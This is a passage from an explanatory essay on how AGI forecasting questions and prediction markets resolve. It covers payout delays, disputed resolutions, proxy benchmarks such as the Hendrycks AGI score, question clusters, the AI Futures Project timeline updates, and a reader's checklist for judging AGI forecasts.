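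The judge rule comes closest to a compromise. A judge who publishes reasons lets others see why a question resolved as it did, even if they disagree. But a forecaster with a good record under one judge may do badly under another. This could have happened to traders who moved from RemNi's judgment to the moderators'. A good record would be more convincing if it came from questions resolved by several judges with different ideas of AGI.

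### Waiting for the money

A late resolution costs traders money even when their forecasts are right. Suppose a contract pays out in five years and a savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar in five years is worth about 82 cents today. A trader who gives AGI a 60% chance should pay at most 49 cents (0.60 × 82) for a yes share and at most 33 cents (0.40 × 82) for a no share.

On most exchanges, a yes share and a no share together cost a dollar, so she can buy no for 33 cents only if yes costs 67. If yes costs between 49 and 67 cents, she does better to leave her money in the bank, so the price can stay well away from 60 without her correcting it. If the contract paid out in a month, that range would be less than half a cent wide. An exchange can also narrow the range by paying interest on traders' stakes.

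A contract on AGI "before 2031" can pay its yes holders next year, but its no holders have to wait until 2031. Traders who want their money soon therefore have a reason to prefer yes, which pushes the price of yes up a little.

Metaculus users have no money at stake but may be impatient for points. A user who gives a high chance to an early date gets a good score soon if she is right, but may not get the bad score until years later if she is wrong. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) tests for this impatience by comparing Metaculus users' calibration on events with a fixed date, such as elections, and events that could happen on any day. The comparison works only if the two kinds of events are otherwise similar, but elections are easier to forecast than technological breakthroughs for many other reasons.

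A delay can also make a settled question look uncertain. Suppose a system passes all of a question's tests in 2030, but a committee confirms this only in 2032. At 4% interest, a share that is certain to pay a dollar in two years is worth 92 cents. A reader who sees that price may think traders have an 8% doubt about AGI, when the discount reflects only the two-year wait for payment.

### Disputed payouts

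When a resolution is disputed, traders who agree completely about an AI system can still win or lose their bets depending on how the resolver interprets a word. Someone who paid 14 cents for a share in an announcement contract makes a profit of 86 cents if the resolver counts a remark like Brockman's as an announcement, and loses the 14 cents otherwise.

Exchanges can soften this by paying an amount in between, as Kalshi did after the Super Bowl. But if traders expect Kalshi to settle a contract at its last traded price, they have a reason to influence that price. Someone who holds 10,000 yes shares gains $1,000 by pushing the last price up 10 cents, and in a small market she might do it by buying a few hundred more.

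An author can also plan for a payout between yes and no. In the Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, a yes requires an AI to beat the community before 2026. If none does, and no clear negative result appears in late 2025, the market resolves to the author's own probability that an existing AI could have done it with a few months of engineering work. If that probability is 55%, each yes share pays 55% of its full value. Nobody loses everything over a close call, and the author promised not to bet. But a trader who paid 60% of a share's full value and was right about the technology could still lose 5% of that value because the author was slightly less confident.

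A refund is the simplest way to settle a dispute, but it cancels profits and doesn't compensate traders for having their money tied up during the dispute. Traders who expect a refund will also care less about the price they pay.

### A good record on a poor proxy

Supporters of stated tests can fairly claim that scores based on those tests are the easiest to check. Critics usually reply that such scores can still mislead if the tests have little to do with what the reader wants to know.

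The 2025 survey supports this reply. Half of its forecasters expected "high-level machine intelligence", as Grace and colleagues define it, by 2030, and the other half expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. A year of checkable results therefore gave readers almost no reason to prefer one group's date for advanced AI over the other's.

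Epoch AI suggests that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one of them thinks the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. No record of benchmark forecasts, however long, can settle that kind of disagreement. It accounts for much of the difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades.

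Metaculus also cautions, about its own record, that some of its AI questions bear more closely on AGI than others. Someone who is badly wrong about hardware will probably be wrong about AGI too, but it is possible to get hardware right and still be wrong about AGI.

So a good record on such questions is more useful for ruling people out than for choosing among those who remain. It can also make a forecast that can't be checked easier to trust. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra graded her own predictions, but the year before, she had come third among the 421 forecasters on questions that other people resolved. Her rank shows that she can forecast AI well when someone else decides the outcome, though it doesn't prove that she graded herself fairly.

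## Can better questions close the gap?

Forecasters score best when they predict whether the written criteria will be met, so an obvious remedy is to write criteria that match the idea of AGI more closely. Some question writers think enough care will nearly close the gap. Others think precise questions tend to depart from what people wanted to know, and that more precision can make this worse.

Metaculus tells question writers to ask about tangible, well-defined facts, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. It prefers a question about the country's score in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, an annual report on political rights and civil liberties. The published score would leave little room for dispute, but it could fall a long way without a collapse, so someone worried about collapse would learn only a little from the forecast.

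The forum post *Types of specification problems in forecasting* takes the middle position that a substitute is fine if it reveals enough about what people care about. A question about a presidential election can safely resolve on credible media reports because, over many past elections, they have nearly always matched the result. AGI has no such record, so nobody can check how often a set of test results or a press release coincides with it.

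### Rigor and relevance

Philip Tetlock, who studied the failed predictions of political experts, described a trade-off between "rigor and relevance" in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015). A rigorous question passes the clairvoyant test and resolves within a set time, leaving no room for debate about who was right. A relevant question bears on something policymakers care about, such as Vladimir Putin's intentions or the stability of the Eurozone. He thinks questions that big can't go into a forecasting tournament as they stand. An organizer can ask about Spanish bond yields instead, but the answer reveals little about whether the Eurozone will survive. Critics compare this to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

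Tetlock wants to "push out the rigor-relevance frontier" because he thinks better methods could give question writers more of both. The five repairs below are attempts to do this for AGI questions, but most gain relevance by giving up some rigor elsewhere.

### Following the spirit of the question

A question writer can add a clause telling the resolver to follow the question's purpose when the literal wording gives an absurd result. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices* calls such results "spurious resolutions". One of its examples is a question about whether a government will nationalize an AI lab. If the United States took over Ford to save its car factories, the question could resolve yes because Ford also had a division researching self-driving cars. A resolver who followed the question's purpose would resolve it no.

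Daniel Reeves's "specific year" market works much like this, since he promised it wouldn't resolve yes on a technicality. A spirit clause works well for Ford because everybody knows what the author had in mind, but with AGI, Greg Brockman and Shane Legg could apply the same clause to the same test results and reach opposite answers. The clause brings back the judge rule for borderline systems, which are the ones people will argue about.

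A narrower clause would have the resolver follow the author's intent only where the wording is ambiguous, and apply clear wording as written even if the result is odd. Forecasters could predict the resolver's decisions more easily, though they would still argue about which wording is clear.

Judging the spirit of a question also takes time. According to Metaculus' *Question Writing*, the site normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. A question about AGI is probably important enough, but a site couldn't resolve hundreds of questions this way.

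If Barnett's question had a spirit clause, the resolver could excuse the office system from building the model car and posing as a human, and resolve the question yes. For the accountant, that would prevent a false no. But if the resolver ruled before anyone noticed that the system misses well-hidden fraud, the yes would be false by her definition. It would also be false for anyone who thinks AGI needs a body.

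### Pricing the gap with a second question

A companion question leaves the original criteria unchanged and asks whether they will give the wrong answer. One example is the small Manifold market on Barnett's question, which stood at 76% in April 2026.

A reader needs a second companion for the opposite error, because AGI could arrive while Barnett's question is still open. If *a* is the chance of no AGI given a yes, and *b* is the chance of AGI given no yes by the deadline, then:

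P(AGI) = P(yes) × (1 − *a*) + P(no yes) × *b*

If Barnett's question has a 50% chance of resolving yes by 2030, *a* is the market's 76%, and *b* is a guess of 20%, then the chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.50 × 0.24 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 22%. If *a* were 40% instead, the chance of AGI would be 40%. The market's 76% comes from seven people betting play money, which is too little evidence to determine which result is closer to the truth.

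More traders would help, but someone would still have to decide how the companion question resolves. On Manifold, its author will decide. If unsure, the author may cancel the market or resolve it to a percentage, probably the average answer from "a couple of AI safety researchers I like". The original question keeps its stated tests because the judgment is now made in the companion question.

Barnett's question would stay open until someone had the office system build the car. The existing companion would stay open too, so the accountant would get no warning of a false no. She would get one from the second companion, but only if its judge shared her idea of AGI.

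### A score out of 100

A graded scale avoids drawing a line between AGI and everything else. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is the most detailed example. It follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The score has ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100 means a system matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult in all of them.

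| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 8 | 9 |
| **Reading and writing** | 6 | 10 |
| **Mathematics** | 4 | 10 |
| **Reasoning about new problems** | 0 | 7 |
| **Working memory** | 2 | 4 |
| **Storing long-term memories** | 0 | 0 |
| **Retrieving long-term memories** | 4 | 4 |
| **Vision** | 0 | 4 |
| **Hearing and speech** | 0 | 6 |
| **Speed** | 3 | 3 |
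| **Total** | 27 | 57 |

The paper divides each domain further. In long-term memory storage, a system can earn four points for learning associations, such as a user's preferences or the steps of a procedure, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. The paper describes tasks and gives examples instead of one fixed exam, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. Different graders may therefore give the same system somewhat different scores.

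In August 2026, the project's page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores were about a year behind the best models.

A question could resolve to a number, such as the highest AGI score at the end of 2027. Someone who predicted 92 would be nearly right if the answer was 89. If the question instead asked whether any system would reach 90, the same person would have answered yes and been wrong.

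But a total can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no ability to store new memories, and recommend publishing all ten domain scores. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. A geometric average, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5 would have scored 0 because one of its domain scores was 0.

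Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* turns the score back into a yes-or-no question. In December 2025, traders gave a 12% chance that a publicly available system would score above 95 before 2027, 44% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. A system with no long-term storage can't pass, because it would lose ten points. But avoiding made-up facts is worth only four points, so a system that constantly invented facts and did everything else perfectly would score 96 and resolve the market yes, though most people would call that a false yes.

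The market can also wrongly resolve no, because the authors or a credible third party must announce the score within six months of the system's release. For GPT-6 Astra, even a high score announced after early March 2027 wouldn't count.

The office system wouldn't lose points for lacking a body or being honest. It might still score below 95 because it is slow with images and can't keep a musical beat. In that case, the accountant could lose her job to it while the market stayed at no. The score doesn't measure auditing ability, so a later version could pass 95 and still miss hidden fraud.

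### Many small questions

Tetlock's answer to the trade-off is to ask a cluster of narrow questions that together bear on a big one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, he would ask about a clash with Japan over disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, defense spending and several other topics. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* describes how the company Good Judgment uses the same technique for businesses.

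Each question gets a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the big claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Then:

new odds = old odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

Suppose the accountant gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do her job by 2030, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. She follows three questions that resolve at the end of 2027:

- An AI prepares a real company's annual accounts without help. She thinks this is twice as likely if AI is on course to do her job, so its ratio is 2.
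- An insurer agrees to cover accounts that an AI has prepared. Its ratio is 1.5.
- No AI finds most of the frauds that auditors have planted in a test. She thinks this is half as likely if AI is on course, so its ratio is 0.5.

Her new odds are 0.43 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.64, a probability of 39%.

Margaret Levi, a political scientist in Tetlock's class, objected that China could have a separate, passing reason for each small move without becoming more aggressive overall. Tetlock agreed that a cluster of such moves doesn't prove growing aggression and only makes it more likely. The multiplication also assumes that each result is independent evidence. If the insurer acted only because of the AI-prepared accounts, the accountant should drop the factor of 1.5, and her estimate falls back to 30%.

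Tetlock was looking for questions of this kind about AI a decade ago (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*). He later helped run a larger experiment, reported in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, asked which plausible events would change each person's estimate, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. An event that will almost certainly not happen counts for little, even if it would change someone's mind completely.

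The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times more informative on average. Two of the popular questions, on the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test bet and on human-machine intelligence parity, scored 0.27% and 0.14% of the maximum. A question about AI systems freezing people's assets or keeping them from voting scored 3.55%.

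The Turing test bet could still be a good guide to AGI. The experiment measured only what people would learn about extinction, and questions about AI doing harm bear more closely on that. There were also only eight raters. The method seems promising, but it requires paying for dozens of interviews and writing all the questions, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest saving it for especially important subjects.

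With a cluster of questions, the accountant doesn't have to classify the office system as AGI or not AGI, so she avoids a single false yes or false no. She would also learn about the system's weakness with fraud, but only because she thought to ask. Each small question can still resolve incorrectly, and her ratios are guesses.

### Leaving out the word AGI

Forecasters can also drop the term "AGI" and name the ability or effect that matters to them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, did so on November 10, 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which arrives when a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all expected this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately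 and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

Someone worried about AI speeding up its own development would find these forecasts more useful than a date for "AGI". Brockman and Legg could also discuss them without first agreeing whether AGI has arrived.

The first definition doesn't pass the clairvoyant test, though. Companies can use people and AI together, so they don't have to choose between the two, and the clairvoyant can't read in a newspaper which they would have chosen. Outsiders also might not know what a lab's unreleased systems can do.

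The group had a similar problem with "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire its human software engineers. It had forecast when such an AI would arrive using data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a coding task AI can complete. The measurements are precise, but in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear what task length corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length did. The update added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

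Named abilities can be vague too. The November post also describes Top-Expert-Dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work. But an AI could do that by matching ordinary accountants, lawyers and managers, without beating the best of them.

Forecasters can check predictions about measurable things without settling what AGI is. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared AI 2027's numerical predictions with what happened and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. Data available by July raised the estimate to about 75%.

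The office system is not Top-Expert-Dominating AI, since it works about as well as a competent employee and misses hidden fraud. The question would therefore correctly resolve no, but that wouldn't help the accountant if her employer bought the system anyway. She could instead forecast whether the number of employed accountants will fall by a fifth by 2030, which official statistics could settle. But that number could mislead her about what AI can do, because a recession could cause the fall without any capable AI, and a law requiring a human signature could prevent it even after AI had learned the job.

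### Tests as training targets

Publishing a list of tests years in advance also gives developers something to train for. A lab that wanted publicity could spend a year teaching a robot to build one model Ferrari. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to a test.

Developers' training for the tests can make a yes without AGI more likely, so the same forecast would imply a lower chance of AGI. In an earlier example, the forecast for a strict question was 30%, with a 60% chance of a yes if AGI arrived and a 5% chance if it didn't, so the implied chance of AGI was about 45%. If training raises that 5% to 20%, the implied chance falls to (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 25%.

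The usual reply is to keep the tests secret or keep changing them. Metaculus once considered holding an annual event to test the most general AI systems on new tasks their developers hadn't seen. Forecasting questions about the event would last a year, giving forecasters regular feedback. One commenter worried that a well-publicized contest would push developers to raise their scores and so speed up AI. Metaculus agreed that the concern was valid and said it would consider the consequences before going ahead.

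ARC Prize's game tests illustrate the limits of keeping questions secret. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on a set of games that the organization keeps mostly private. About three months after GPT-5.5's release, GPT-5.6 scored roughly twenty times as high as GPT-5.5, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and above 90% on both earlier versions of the test. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human on nearly every ARC-AGI-3 level. Much of this may be real improvement at unfamiliar games, but developers who can't train on the exact games can still practice on similar ones.

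A model's score also depends on how testers set it up. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers raised one model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. With the new settings, the model kept its private reasoning between steps, and the software condensed older material instead of deleting it. If a question names a score but not the settings, the resolver has to choose between such results.

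Changing the tests creates a problem for anyone forecasting over several years. The Decoder reported that when the firm Artificial Analysis replaced three worn-out tests in its index of AI models, the top score fell from 73 to 50. The models hadn't become worse, but a forecaster who had predicted a score of 80 would have been predicting the result of a different set of tests. Forecasters also can't read secret tests beforehand, so they have to trust whoever writes them, much as they trust a judge.

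New tests therefore reduce false yeses caused by training for a known list, but they may still not measure the right thing. If a developer prepared the office system for last year's accounting exam, a new exam would probably expose that. But it would reveal the system's weakness with hidden fraud only if the examiner included some.

### Reading a forecast about AGI

Four questions are worth asking before using a date or probability from a headline.

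1. Who decides? It may be the site's staff, the question's author, a panel or the forecaster herself. Look for a named replacement if the question will stay open for years.
2. On what evidence? Metaculus tells question writers to check whether they are forecasting a particular source more than the "true answer". Readers can do the same, and can check what happens if the source disappears.
3. What would trigger a yes without AGI? Try to imagine the least impressive system, or the most boastful press release, that would meet the criteria.
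4. What would delay a yes after AGI arrived? Common causes are a test that nobody runs, a skill that nobody needs, a score that arrives too late and a company that never uses the word.
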